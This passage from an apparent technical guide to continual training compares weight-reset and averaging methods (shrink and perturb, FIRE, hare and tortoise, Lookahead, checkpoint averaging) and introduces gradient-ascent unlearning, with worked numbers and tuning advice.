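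Transformers also normalize their activations, rescaling them to a standard size before most computations. This cancels much of the shrinkage from earlier layers. Without it, a 24-layer network shrunk by a factor of 0.6 would multiply its logits by about 0.000005 and give every token almost the same probability. But normalization does not restore the balance between the residual paths. Shrinking also spreads each head's attention more evenly over the text, because a head multiplies queries by keys to get its attention scores, and shrinking both weight matrices by 0.6 multiplies those scores by 0.36.

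The ResNet also has residual connections and normalization, but only extreme shrinking damaged its predictions. The method can therefore work where the proof does not apply. A developer still has to measure what shrinking does to a transformer.

### Why it might work

Ash and Adams think shrinking helps by balancing the gradients from old and new data. A warm-started network predicts its old examples confidently, so those examples produce small gradients. Unfamiliar examples produce larger gradients and dominate the first training steps. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct class's logit has size $1 - P_{\text{correct}}$. Suppose the network gives an old example and a new one the logits in the table above. The correct class is A for the old example and C for the new one.

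| Size of the gradient | Before shrinking | After shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Old example, A correct | 0.133 | 0.517 |
| New example, C correct | 0.984 | 0.796 |
| Ratio of new to old | 7.4 | 1.5 |

The smaller weights also reduce the gradients further back in the network, but by the same factor for both examples. Ash and Adams measured gradients in a ResNet and found that shrink and perturb did even out the contributions of the two halves of the data. Noise alone can also even them out, but it destroys more of what the network has learned. In one experiment, adding a lot of noise without shrinking brought a warm-started ResNet to 54.4% accuracy, close to the 55.2% of a fresh one, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34.

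This explanation is incomplete at best. In a three-layer network without biases, multiplying only the last layer by 0.216 gives the same logits as multiplying every layer by 0.6, so it balances the gradients at the output equally well. Yet when Ash and Adams changed only the last layer of a ResNet, the network did no better than with an ordinary warm start. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, also found that the gap between old and new gradients closed by itself after about 100 of nearly 40,000 training steps. Such a brief imbalance could still send training in a bad direction, but their experiment did not test this.

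Another possibility is that smaller weights change faster, since shrinking them to 40% makes a step of the same size 2.5 times as large relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising this relative step size, or effective learning rate, again can recover much of the feature learning seen early in training. If this is the main reason shrinking helps, a developer who re-warms the learning rate for each update already gets some of the benefit.

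### Accuracy against training time

Ash and Adams also gave a ResNet 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images at a time and, after each addition, trained it on everything collected so far. With an ordinary warm start, the gap between it and a network retrained from scratch grew as more images arrived. More shrinking generally improved accuracy but lengthened training, because the network had more to relearn. With a shrink factor of 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, the ResNet matched retraining from scratch and trained much faster. Some smaller factors outperformed retraining and still took less time. Adding noise often improved accuracy and sped up training. When the factor and the noise were both very small, the weights were too close to zero for the network to learn reliably.

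They found the same pattern when a small recurrent network learned to classify film reviews, so the effect is not limited to images.

The method also helped when the second dataset differed from the first. An ordinary warm start often did better than random weights when the second dataset was small, but worse when it was large. With a shrink factor of 0.3 and a noise scale of 0.0001, shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two, so a developer who uses it does not have to guess the dataset size at which random weights become the better choice.

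Applying shrink and perturb at every step would amount to adding noise and using much stronger weight decay than usual. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99997, so shrinking them to 40% would take about 30,000 steps even if the gradients never pushed them back up. Shrink and perturb improved even ResNets that Ash and Adams had trained with nearly as much weight decay as the networks could tolerate. However, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found that weight decay combined with layer normalization was highly effective at maintaining plasticity on several artificial streams and in Atari games.

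### Opposite meanings of the shrink factor

Some papers define the shrink factor as the fraction of each old weight that is kept, and others as the fraction that is removed, so copying a value from one paper into another's code can be a serious mistake. Jučas (2025), in the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, uses the second definition, as do Han and colleagues.

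| Source | Rule | Old weight kept at a setting of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | $\lambda w_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}$ | 80% |
| Verwimp and colleagues | $\alpha w_{\text{old}} + \beta w_{\text{random}}$ | 80% |
| Han and colleagues | $(1-\lambda) w_{\text{old}} + \lambda w_{\text{initial}}$ | 20% |
| Jučas | $(1-\lambda) w_{\text{old}} + \text{noise}$ | 20% |

Some captions in the appendix to Ash and Adams's paper even reverse the meaning given in its main text.

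The amount of noise also differs. Han and colleagues tie it to the shrinkage, so a setting of 0.8 adds 80% of the initial weights, while a noise scale of 0.01 adds only 1%. If both methods keep 20% of an old weight of 1.5 and the initial weight is 0.2, Han and colleagues' rule gives $0.30 + 0.16 = 0.46$, while a noise scale of 0.01 gives $0.30 + 0.002 = 0.302$.

The two rules also affect normalization layers differently. These layers multiply activations by trainable gains that normally start at 1. Mixing in the initial weights moves the gains back towards 1, but shrinking every parameter moves them towards 0.

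### Applying and tuning it

Patil and colleagues apply shrink and perturb to protein models at the start of each release, drawing the noise from the distribution that supplied the original random weights. A careful version of the procedure has six steps:

1. Measure the model's loss on the old and new releases.
2. Shrink the weights and add scaled noise from a freshly initialized copy.
3. Reset the optimizer.
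4. Measure the losses again before any training.
5. Warm up the learning rate and train on the new release, with replay if possible.
6. Compare the result with an ordinary warm start that used the same data and number of steps.

The main setting is the share of the old weights to keep. Han and colleagues tried keeping 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in their image experiments, and 20% worked best on every dataset. Verwimp and colleagues kept 40% without tuning and found that the amount of noise made no visible difference. A developer could reasonably try three or four shares in this range with the noise scale fixed at 0.01 or below. Each trial has to run long enough for the model to recover, because heavy shrinking slows learning at first and a short run would make it look worse than it is.

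A jump in loss between steps 1 and 4 is normal. The method has done damage if the loss on old releases is still higher at the end of training than it would be after an ordinary warm start. The developer should also test skills that the new release does not cover, since training on it is unlikely to restore them.

Ash and Adams, Verwimp and colleagues, and Han and colleagues all kept old data in the training mixture, which repaired much of what shrinking had disturbed. A developer without old data should therefore start with much milder shrinking. Repeated shrinking adds to the risk, since ten updates with a factor of 0.6 would reduce the original weights to 0.6% of their size if training restored nothing. Shrinking a model that still learns well disturbs what it has learned for no obvious benefit. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that larger language models lose plasticity later, so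 it makes sense to test how well the model still learns before deciding whether to shrink it.

### Faster updates on CIFAR-100

Verwimp and colleagues asked how much computation a warm start can save when all the old data are available. They trained a ResNet on 70 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, then on all 100. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached and how quickly it matched the final accuracy of a network trained from random weights. They did not count the computation used in the first round, since the developer has already done that training.

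| Method | Best accuracy | Speed relative to random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 65.9% | 1.00 |
| Ordinary warm start | 65.3% | Never matched it |
| Shrink and perturb | 66.4% | 1.20 |
| Penalty towards the initial weights | 68.6% | 1.66 |
| Both | 68.9% | 1.82 |
| Both, with selected old images | 69.5% | 1.84 |
| Both, with selected old images and a shorter schedule | 68.3% | 5.32 |

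The selection step used the easiest 10% and the hardest 10% of the old images one-tenth as often as the rest. The shorter schedule lowered the learning rate four times as fast.

The warm start never caught up with starting over until shrink and perturb was added, which made it 20% faster than starting over. The penalty alone helped more, and adding shrink and perturb to it gave a modest further gain. The largest speed-up came from the shorter schedule, which failed when Verwimp and colleagues used it without the other changes. Some of the gain comes from better training in general, because the penalty also raised the accuracy of networks trained from random weights to 67.9%. The full combination was 4.3 times as fast as that stronger baseline.

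### FIRE

Han and colleagues designed FIRE to avoid choosing a shrink factor. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. If it stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, a shrink factor of 0.4 changes these to 0.8 and 0.2, and the first is still four times as strong. FIRE instead looks for the closest matrix that treats all directions equally:

$$\min_{\widetilde{W}} \|W - \widetilde{W}\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \widetilde{W}^\top \widetilde{W} = I$$

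The first expression is the sum of squared changes to the weights, which measures how much of the old state the reset discards. The constraint makes the matrix orthogonal, so it does not stretch any vector. The exact solution is $\widetilde{W} = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$. In the example, it sets both stretch factors to 1 and leaves the directions unchanged.

Under simplifying assumptions, Han and colleagues prove that moving the weights closer to orthogonal lowers an upper bound on the sharpness of the loss and keeps units from becoming much less active than others in their layer. Random initial weights are often designed to have similar properties.

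Computing the exact solution is slow for large matrices, so FIRE approximates it. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow 1.5X - 0.5\,X X^\top X$$

Each repetition changes a stretch of $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which moves it towards 1. In the example, five repetitions raise the smaller stretch from 0.24 to 0.36, 0.51, 0.70, 0.88 and 0.98, while the larger starts at 0.97 and stays close to 1. A final rescaling adjusts for layers with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. On one image network, the whole reset took 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.002 for shrink and perturb.

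For language, Han and colleagues used a GPT model with 0.1 billion parameters. They pretrained it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, then continued training on a mixture of those articles and OpenWebText, a larger set of web pages. They started the second stage from the checkpoint with the best validation loss and from checkpoints after 30,000 and 60,000 steps, by which point the model had begun to overfit.

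Shrink and perturb lowered the loss in the second stage compared with an ordinary warm start. Han and colleagues tuned it separately for each checkpoint, and the best settings scaled the old weights to 50%, 20% and 50% of their size. FIRE did better with five repetitions for every checkpoint, and its advantage over the ordinary warm start was largest from the latest checkpoint. When all the weights were reset, the model never caught up with the ordinary warm start, even though the same full reset had often helped image classifiers.

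The uneven settings for shrink and perturb support the complaint that it is hard to tune, although Han and colleagues tried only three values. The experiment also resembles the original image tests more than commercial pretraining, because the first dataset was small enough for the model to overfit. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested FIRE on larger language models or without access to old data.

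FIRE also requires choosing which layers to orthogonalize. In a vision transformer, Han and colleagues orthogonalized only the query and key matrices, because treating the other layers brought no clear benefit and sometimes hurt. On this network, unlike the others, shrink and perturb did about as well as FIRE. Other tests of shrink and perturb on sequence models are scarce. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) tests it on two artificial sequence-to-sequence tasks and describes plasticity in such models as largely unexplored.

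### Starting a larger language model from a smaller one

In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) used the method differently, to initialize wider language models from smaller trained ones. The wider models had up to 1.2 billion parameters, the most of any language model in these experiments. The researchers copied each small weight matrix into a larger one, filled the remaining entries with zeros, multiplied all the entries by 0.4 and added noise.

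The noise is essential here because a new unit with only zero weights is always inactive, so its outgoing weights receive no gradient. Its incoming weights receive none either, because their gradient passes back through the outgoing ones. When Mallik and colleagues grew a model from 32 to 286 million parameters, the final loss was 2.76 without noise, 2.50 with a noise level of 0.0001 and 2.46 with 0.1. Shrinking keeps the copied part from dominating the new units, and factors of 0.2 to 0.4 usually worked best.

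They also tested Net2Net, which duplicates units and rescales their outgoing weights so that the larger model initially makes nearly the same predictions as the smaller one. On language, shrinking and perturbing led to lower losses than Net2Net, so preserving the old predictions closely seems to matter less than making the new capacity usable.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the model that started from a smaller one learned faster than the one trained from scratch. It averaged 34.9% on six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the model trained from scratch averaged 32.6%. Mallik and colleagues trained one model of each kind and treat the benchmark result only as a sanity check.

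The benefit shrinks as the larger model's size increases relative to the smaller one's. For a model with 287 million parameters, starting from a smaller model lowered the loss at the largest compute budget only if the larger model was less than about 4.6 times the size of the smaller one. Once Mallik and colleagues included the compute used to train the smaller model, no amount of growth helped at the two largest budgets. They recommend doubling the smaller model's size and training on no more than about 20 tokens per parameter, far fewer than many commercial models receive.

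These runs used no weight decay, which might have provided some of the same benefit. They also don't test continual learning directly, because both models trained on the same web text and nobody measured forgetting. They do show that language models of this size can recover after their inherited weights are shrunk by 60%, and still benefit from what remains.

### More selective resets

Shrink and perturb treats all weights alike, whereas DASH (direction-aware shrinking) compares the direction of the weights with that of the loss gradient. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) describes the aim as retaining useful features while removing what the network has merely memorized. In tests by Han and colleagues, DASH was the best method for the vision transformer when the first round of training used 10% of the images. But when data arrived in ten stages, accuracy dropped sharply after each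 DASH reset, but not after shrink and perturb. DASH also took 69 seconds per reset on the network where FIRE took 0.06, because it has to compute gradients on the data.

Continual backpropagation and ReDo reset individual units. Continual backpropagation tracks a unit's usefulness with a running average:

$$u \leftarrow \eta u + (1-\eta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's activity, the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights, and $\eta$ sets how slowly the average changes. The method regularly gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so that they do not affect the output until training changes those outgoing weights. It does not reset these units again for a while, so that they have time to learn.

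ReDo considers only how active a unit is relative to its layer. Suppose one unit has an activity of 0.5 and outgoing weights whose absolute values add up to 0.2, while another has an activity of 0.1 and outgoing weights that add up to 3. Multiplying the two numbers gives usefulness scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so continual backpropagation would reset the first unit sooner, while ReDo would reset the second.

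Neither method did well in Han and colleagues' image tests, which fits earlier evidence that preserving trainability does little for generalizability. Continual backpropagation can also cause severe forgetting. Jučas trained a small network on 2,500 digit-recognition tasks without replay. Each new task scrambled the pixels differently, and the first task returned every 100 tasks. Continual backpropagation forgot more than ordinary training, L2 regularization, Adam, or shrink and perturb, and it retained the first task no better after 25 repetitions.

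Shrink and perturb balanced learning and remembering well over the first tasks, but retained the repeated task less well than ordinary training did. Most of the settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for plasticity, so gentler settings might cause less forgetting. Jučas also tried shrinking and perturbing the least useful units instead of replacing them completely, which reduced forgetting but also noticeably reduced plasticity.

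## Hare and tortoise: resetting fast weights to a slow average

Shrink and perturb moves a network towards weights that contain no knowledge, so performance drops at each reset and the network has to recover. Lee and colleagues designed hare and tortoise as a gentler alternative that resets the network to a running average of its own recent weights.

### The algorithm

The method keeps two copies of the model. The hare trains in the usual way, while the tortoise is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the hare's weights. With $h$ for the hare's weights and $t$ for the tortoise's, training works as follows:

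1. Update the hare on a batch of data: $h \leftarrow h - \eta \nabla L(h)$.
2. Move the tortoise slightly towards the hare: $t \leftarrow m\,t + (1-m)\,h$.
3. Every $r$ steps, copy the tortoise's weights into the hare: $h \leftarrow t$.
4. Use the tortoise whenever the model has to make predictions.

The momentum $m$ sets how slowly the tortoise changes. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the tortoise and 1.5 in the hare. With a momentum of 0.9, the next update moves the tortoise's weight to 1.05, and a reset would then set the hare's weight to 1.05 as well. With a momentum of 0.999, the same update would move the tortoise's weight only to 1.0005.

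Without step 3, this is plain weight averaging, which has no effect on training. The reset makes the hare continue from the average. Lee and colleagues suggest this helps because the hare restarts from good weights, and because the jump can move it out of a poor local minimum. They did not test either explanation directly.

### The analogy with the brain

The design comes from the theory of complementary learning systems, which McClelland and colleagues published in 1995. In this theory, the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and passes them to the neocortex, which builds long-term knowledge slowly. The hippocampus then forgets, making room for new experiences. Lee and colleagues compare the hare to the hippocampus, the tortoise to the neocortex and the reset to forgetting.

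The analogy to the brain is not evidence that the method works. The tortoise never trains on examples and has no mechanism for separating general knowledge from incidental detail. It keeps whatever stayed constant in the hare's weights, including persistent errors. Researchers have also used the same theory to justify different slow networks, such as ones trained with a self-supervised objective. Good results on image classifiers would not confirm the theory of the brain either.

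### How momentum and the reset interval interact

The tortoise gives a share $(1-m)m^k$ to the hare's weights from $k$ steps ago. If training has gone on long enough, the average age of those weights is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} k\,(1-m)\,m^k = \frac{m}{1-m}$$

The tortoise's lag is 999 steps for a momentum $m$ of 0.999 and 199 steps for 0.995. If the last reset was $r$ steps ago, a share $m^r$ of the tortoise comes directly from weights before that reset.

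To see what a reset undoes, suppose a weight in the hare moves by the same amount $v$ at every step. After $r$ steps it has moved $rv$ since the last reset, and its distance from the tortoise is

$$d = v\,\frac{m}{1-m}\,(1-m^r)$$

The reset moves the fast weights (the hare) back to their slow average (the tortoise). Lee and colleagues used one pair of settings for images and another for reinforcement learning on Atari games. With batches of 256, ten passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take about 1,960 steps.

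| | CIFAR-10 | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Steps between resets | 1,960 | 4,000 |
| Lag in steps | 999 | 199 |
| Share of the tortoise from before the last reset | 14% | Practically zero |
| Steady progress that a reset undoes | 44% | 5% |

On CIFAR-10, the reset reverses nearly half of any steady movement in the weights, so part of its effect is to limit how far they move. On Atari, it mainly removes noise. If the weights fluctuate independently from step to step, averaging reduces the fluctuations to about 5% of their original size, but the reset also sets the hare back by about 199 steps out of 4,000. Older knowledge can survive the reset on Atari only if the hare inherited it from the previous tortoise and did not overwrite it. The Atari results therefore provide little evidence about the tortoise as a long-term store.

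Measuring the reset interval in passes through the data also makes the method depend on dataset size. On a tenth of CIFAR-10, ten passes take only 200 steps, and a reset then undoes 91% of the progress made since the last one, if progress is steady. Resetting this strongly could stop a network from memorizing wrong labels, which is different from restoring its ability to learn after it has memorized them. On all of Tiny ImageNet, ten passes take about 3,910 steps, and only 2% of the tortoise's average comes from before the last reset.

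### Results on images

Lee and colleagues tested the method on the noisy warm starts that had damaged generalization in their earlier experiments. They gave every method L2 regularization and data augmentation, and they used a momentum of 0.999 with a reset every ten passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, hare and tortoise did better than shrink and perturb, and better than networks trained from random weights. Some of its advantage over these fresh networks probably comes from averaging, which can improve them too. On Tiny ImageNet, where the warm start had done the most damage, shrink and perturb worked better, but neither method fully repaired the damage. Shrink and perturb reached 37.6%, compared with 46.3% for a fresh network with augmentation.

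They also tested a plain EMA with the same momentum, which is hare and tortoise without the reset. The plain EMA improved accuracy, especially for the vision transformer they used on CIFAR-100, but hare and tortoise consistently did better, so the reset helps beyond the effect of averaging. Hare and tortoise also did better than self-distillation, which penalizes the network when its predictions differ from those of its average.

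A longer experiment divided each dataset into ten parts and trained the network for 100 passes in each of ten phases. The share of random labels fell from half in the first phase to none in the last. In one version the network could train on all the data so far, and in the other it had a buffer of 5,000 examples.

| Data access | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All data so far | Hare and tortoise did better, without sudden drops after resets | Shrink and perturb did better, despite sudden drops |
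| Buffer of 5,000 examples | Hare and tortoise still did well | Shrink and perturb's lead narrowed |

The narrower gap fits the idea that a harsh reset does more harm when the network cannot retrain to recover what it has lost. A developer with plenty of old data and a badly damaged model may still prefer the harsher method.

### Results on Atari

The Atari-100k benchmark measures how well an agent learns each of 26 video games from 100,000 interactions. Many reinforcement learning agents already keep an EMA of their network, called a target network, to stabilize training. Hare and tortoise can use this copy as the tortoise, so the method needs only one more line of code and no extra memory.

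Lee and colleagues added the method to DrQ, an agent with a small network, and to BBF, a stronger agent with a 15-layer ResNet. The table shows scores relative to human performance, where 1 is human level. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the influence of a few exceptional games.

| Agent | Interquartile mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 0.243 | 0.468 |
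| DrQ, shrink and perturb | 0.139 | 0.458 |
| DrQ, hare and tortoise | 0.287 | 0.471 |
| DrQ, final layers reset every 40,000 steps | 0.288 | 0.532 |
| DrQ, both of the above | 0.328 | 0.584 |
| DrQ, final layers reset every 20,000 steps | 0.332 | 0.694 |
| BBF without its self-supervised objective | 0.826 | 1.737 |
| The same, with hare and tortoise | 0.891 | 1.719 |
| BBF with its self-supervised objective | 0.940 | 2.175 |

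BBF already reset its final layers and used shrink and perturb, so the rise from 0.826 to 0.891 was in addition to any gain from those two methods. However, Lee and colleagues had removed BBF's extra training objective, predicting future states, because they thought it also kept the network close to its average. The complete BBF agent scored higher than the version with hare and tortoise, but took 2.8 GPU hours instead of 1.4.

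The improvement was also uneven. Hare and tortoise raised BBF's score in 14 games and lowered it in 12, and the mean over all games fell slightly. The baseline scores came from the original BBF paper, so small differences in set-up may have affected the comparison.

### Does the reset restore plasticity or improve ordinary training?

A nearly identical method improves networks that train on a single fixed dataset without a warm start. *Switch EMA* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) copies the averaged weights into the training network after each pass through the data.

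| Network and task | Ordinary training | Plain EMA | Switch EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 accuracy | 76.91% | 77.16% | 77.61% |
| DeiT-S vision transformer, ImageNet accuracy | 80.0% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
| BERT-Base, WikiText-103 perplexity | 29.92 | 29.57 | 29.46 |

These gains are small, and on WikiText-103 most of the improvement came from averaging alone. The experiments usually used a momentum of 0.9999 for plain EMA and 0.999 for Switch EMA, so they isolate the effect of the reset less cleanly than the comparison by Lee and colleagues. Even so, better results after adding hare and tortoise do not prove that a model had lost plasticity. A developer can test for this by also applying the method to a fresh network and checking whether the warm-started one gains more.

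The vision transformer's accuracy depended on the reset interval. It was 80.6% with a reset after every pass, 79.5% with two resets per pass, and 78.9% with one every five passes. The last two results are worse than ordinary training. Li, Tian and colleagues suggest that very frequent resets disrupt the optimizer's running averages, which are based on gradients computed at the weights before the reset.

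### Lookahead

The idea of resetting fast weights to slow ones is older. Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed it as a general way to stabilize training. Their method takes $k$ steps with any optimizer, moves the slow weights part of the way towards the result, and restarts the fast weights from there:

$$t \leftarrow t + \alpha\,(h-t), \qquad h \leftarrow t$$

The Lookahead experiments on ImageNet used $k=5$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Lookahead's slow weights are also an EMA, but they average only the fast weights at the end of each cycle, whereas the tortoise averages the fast weights from every step.

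Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple quadratic loss with random noise, where ordinary gradient descent never settles completely. For a single weight, let $q$ be the fraction of its distance from the minimum that remains after $k$ steps without noise. Their result then simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{variance with Lookahead}}{\text{variance without}} = \frac{\alpha\,(1+q)}{2-\alpha\,(1-q)}$$

If each of five steps removes a tenth of the distance, then $q = 0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and Lookahead with $\alpha=0.5$ reduces the variance to 44% of its usual value. A lower learning rate would also reduce the variance, but in the Lookahead paper's simulations, Lookahead reached the same final loss faster over a range of settings.

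In practice, Lookahead mostly sped up training. On ImageNet, with a fast learning-rate decay, a 50-layer ResNet reached 75.1% accuracy after 50 passes through the data with Lookahead and 74.4% without it. On CIFAR-100, the final accuracy was 78.3% with Lookahead and 78.2% without it.

Reptile, which Abbes and colleagues combined with replay, uses the same update as Lookahead. The table compares how much steady movement remains after a reset under each method's settings.

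| Method | Steps between resets | Steady progress kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hare and tortoise, CIFAR-10 | 1,960 | 56% |
| Hare and tortoise, Atari | 4,000 | 95% |
| Lookahead, ImageNet | 5 | 50% |
| Reptile, language models | 500 | 10% |

Reptile lowered the final losses even though it kept so little. The calculation therefore overstates how much a reset harms a real network, whose weights do not move in straight lines and which can quickly relearn much of what it loses.

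### Averaging during fine-tuning

Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Forget About It*, tested whether resets reduce forgetting when a language model learns several tasks in turn. They compared Lookahead with their own method, sequential fine-tuning with averaging (SFA), which mixes the current weights with a fixed checkpoint $a$, usually the model from the start of the task:

$$w \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\,w$$

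The tortoise is a moving average, so the old model's share of it shrinks with every step. With a momentum of 0.999, only about 1% of the tortoise comes directly from the previous release after 4,600 steps on a new one. Hare and tortoise therefore slows the model's movement without keeping it near any particular earlier state, whereas SFA keeps pulling the weights towards the same checkpoint.

One experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and then on law. SFA and a single average at the end of training retained the same accuracy on mathematics, but SFA scored about two points higher on law. An EMA used only for evaluation retained slightly more mathematics but learned less law. As in the image experiments, training from the average provided a benefit that averaging alone did not.

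They also trained low-rank adapters for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four text-classification tasks in sequence.

| Method | Average final accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFA | 79.9% |
| Lookahead | 79.6% |
| AIMMerging, which combines replay with adaptive averaging | 78.9% |
| Replay | 78.6% |

The differences are small and depend on model size. At 1.7 billion parameters, SFA scored 2.7 points below AIMMerging. When Kleiman and colleagues trained all the weights of this smaller model, SFA reached 78.4%, replay 78.8% and both together 79.8%, so averaging and replay can complement each other. They also found that lowering the learning rate of ordinary sequential training narrowed SFA's advantage. These experiments measured retention over a few tasks, so they cannot show whether resets prevent a gradual loss of plasticity.

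### Averaging checkpoints during pretraining

Language-model developers more often average weights without resetting the model to the average. They save checkpoints during training, average some of them, and evaluate or publish the result while training continues from the unaveraged weights. This can replace the final learning-rate decay, because averaging and decay both reduce the noise in the weights. A developer who updates a model repeatedly can then keep the learning rate constant and avoid a separate decay run for every release.

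*Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compares a well-tuned cosine schedule with weight averaging under either a constant learning rate or one that decays as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The models had 150 and 300 million parameters and were trained on up to 32 times the compute-optimal amount of data. The paper concludes that averaging is an effective alternative to the cosine schedule when the length of training is not known in advance.

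*SwaFlow* (2026) applies the idea to a three-billion-parameter flow model, which generates text by gradually transforming noise. Training used no learning-rate decay and saved the model every 20 billion tokens. An EMA computed afterwards from those checkpoints lowered the held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968. Its momentum at step $t$ was

$$m_t = 2^{-100/t}$$

so a checkpoint's weight in the average halves after about 1% of the training so far. This lets the average cover a longer period as training goes on, whereas a fixed momentum always covers the same number of steps.

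Old weights can also hold the average back. *EMA Without the Lag* (Block and Zhang, 2025) found that an EMA makes fine-tuning more stable but can trail behind ordinary training. With a correction for the lag, the average did better than both a standard EMA and ordinary training on several benchmarks. An equal average of recent checkpoints is a simpler remedy. *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses it as a baseline and cites evidence that it gives lower and more stable validation loss than other weightings, including an EMA. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), which studies models learning to handle longer documents, explains that averaging only the last few checkpoints smooths out fluctuations without including outdated weights.

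This evidence supports averaging in language-model pretraining, but not resetting to the average, since none of these models continued training from it. Abbes and colleagues did test resets in continual pretraining, using Reptile. Patil and colleagues applied hare and tortoise itself to protein models and used a search to select a momentum of 0.931 and a reset every 559 steps. With that momentum, the tortoise lags the hare by less than 14 steps, so the method behaves much more like the Atari version than the image version.

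### Memory, tuning and signs of failure

Hare and tortoise adds little computation, but it needs a second copy of the weights. For a model with seven billion parameters, the copy takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter. *Through the River* (2025) describes the extra copy as a bottleneck in large-scale pretraining. Checkpoint averaging avoids keeping this copy in the processor's memory, because the developer can compute the average later from saved checkpoints.

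The tortoise's weights should be stored as 32-bit numbers. If a weight is 1.0 in the tortoise and 1.1 in the hare, a step with momentum 0.999 adds only 0.0001 to the tortoise's weight. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has no value between 1 and about 1.008, so the result rounds back to 1.0 at every step and the weight never changes.

Lee and colleagues found that a range of momentum values and reset intervals improved on an ordinary warm start, and that higher momentum generally worked better. The vision transformer in *Switch EMA* was more sensitive. A developer could tune the method in three steps:

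1. Train without resets while tracking averages with different momentum values, and choose the one with the lowest held-out loss.
2. Start with a reset interval of about five times the lag. With a momentum of 0.999, this is about 5,000 steps, and each reset undoes a fifth of steady progress.
3. Compare the result with ordinary training and with a plain EMA at the chosen momentum, on both old and new data.

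Copying a momentum value from another paper can go wrong because some formulas apply it to the new weights instead of the old average. *Switch EMA* does this in its main equation but not in its pseudocode. Implementers must also choose whether to keep, average or reset the optimizer's state each time the fast weights return to the slow average. Zhang and colleagues tried all three with Lookahead, and each sped up training on CIFAR-10.

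Three patterns suggest that the settings are wrong. If the tortoise's loss on new data stays well above the hare's long after a release begins, the average is too slow. If the hare's loss just before each reset stops falling while ordinary training continues to improve, the resets are undoing too much. If the two copies have almost the same weights at every reset, the method has become ordinary training that uses extra memory. The weights also stay close when the learning rate is near zero, because the hare's weights then hardly change.

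To check that the method preserves plasticity, the developer should also test how well copies of the tortoise learn after successive releases. If they learn no better than copies of a model trained without resets, a stronger reset may be worth its drawbacks, as it was on Tiny ImageNet.

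## Gradient ascent: pushing the model away from withdrawn data

Gradient ascent raises a model's loss on withdrawn records and is meant to remove what the model learned from them. Replay, penalties on change and weight averaging can all preserve that knowledge.

### The forget set in a data stream

For release $t$ of a stream, the forget set contains the examples that were in the last release and are missing from this one:

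$$F_t = D_{t-1} \setminus D_t$$

A developer can find withdrawn data by comparing two files. Patil and colleagues point out that in UniProt's data, one identifier can stand for several sequences and one sequence can have several identifiers. Comparing sequences rather than identifiers avoids counting a renamed protein as withdrawn. The releases also keep only the longest sequence in each cluster, so a sequence can disappear because a longer version was added. Patil and colleagues treat withdrawn sequences as examples of what is probably not a protein, which is right for a pseudogene but wrong for a sequence replaced by a longer version.

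Training then minimizes the loss on current data minus a small weight $\gamma$ times the loss on the forget set:

$$J(w) = L_{\text{current}}(w) - \gamma\, L_{\text{forget}}(w)$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is sequential training. Without the first term it is pure gradient ascent.

### Why the loss runs away

The loss on a token, $-\ln P_{\text{correct}}$, has no upper limit. The gradient makes this worse. With softmax probabilities, an ascent step of size $s$ on the logits gives

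$$z_{\text{correct}} \leftarrow z_{\text{correct}} - s\,(1-P_{\text{correct}}), \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + s\,P_j$$

In ordinary training, the updates shrink as $P_{\text{correct}}$ approaches 1, because the factor $1-P_{\text{correct}}$ approaches zero. Gradient ascent pushes $P_{\text{correct}}$ toward zero, so the factor approaches 1 and the updates are largest when the model has already forgotten the data.

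Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the withdrawn text contains token A. The table shows repeated ascent steps with $s = 1$.

| Steps | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Loss on A | Next change to A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 1.20, 1.60, 0.20 | 0.351, 0.521, 0.129 | 1.05 | −0.65 |
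| 4 | −0.30, 2.84, 0.45 | 0.038, 0.881, 0.081 | 3.27 | −0.96 |
| 6 | −2.25, 4.68, 0.57 | 0.001, 0.983, 0.016 | 6.95 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −6.25, 8.65, 0.60 | 0.0000003, 0.9997, 0.0003 | 14.90 | −1.00 |

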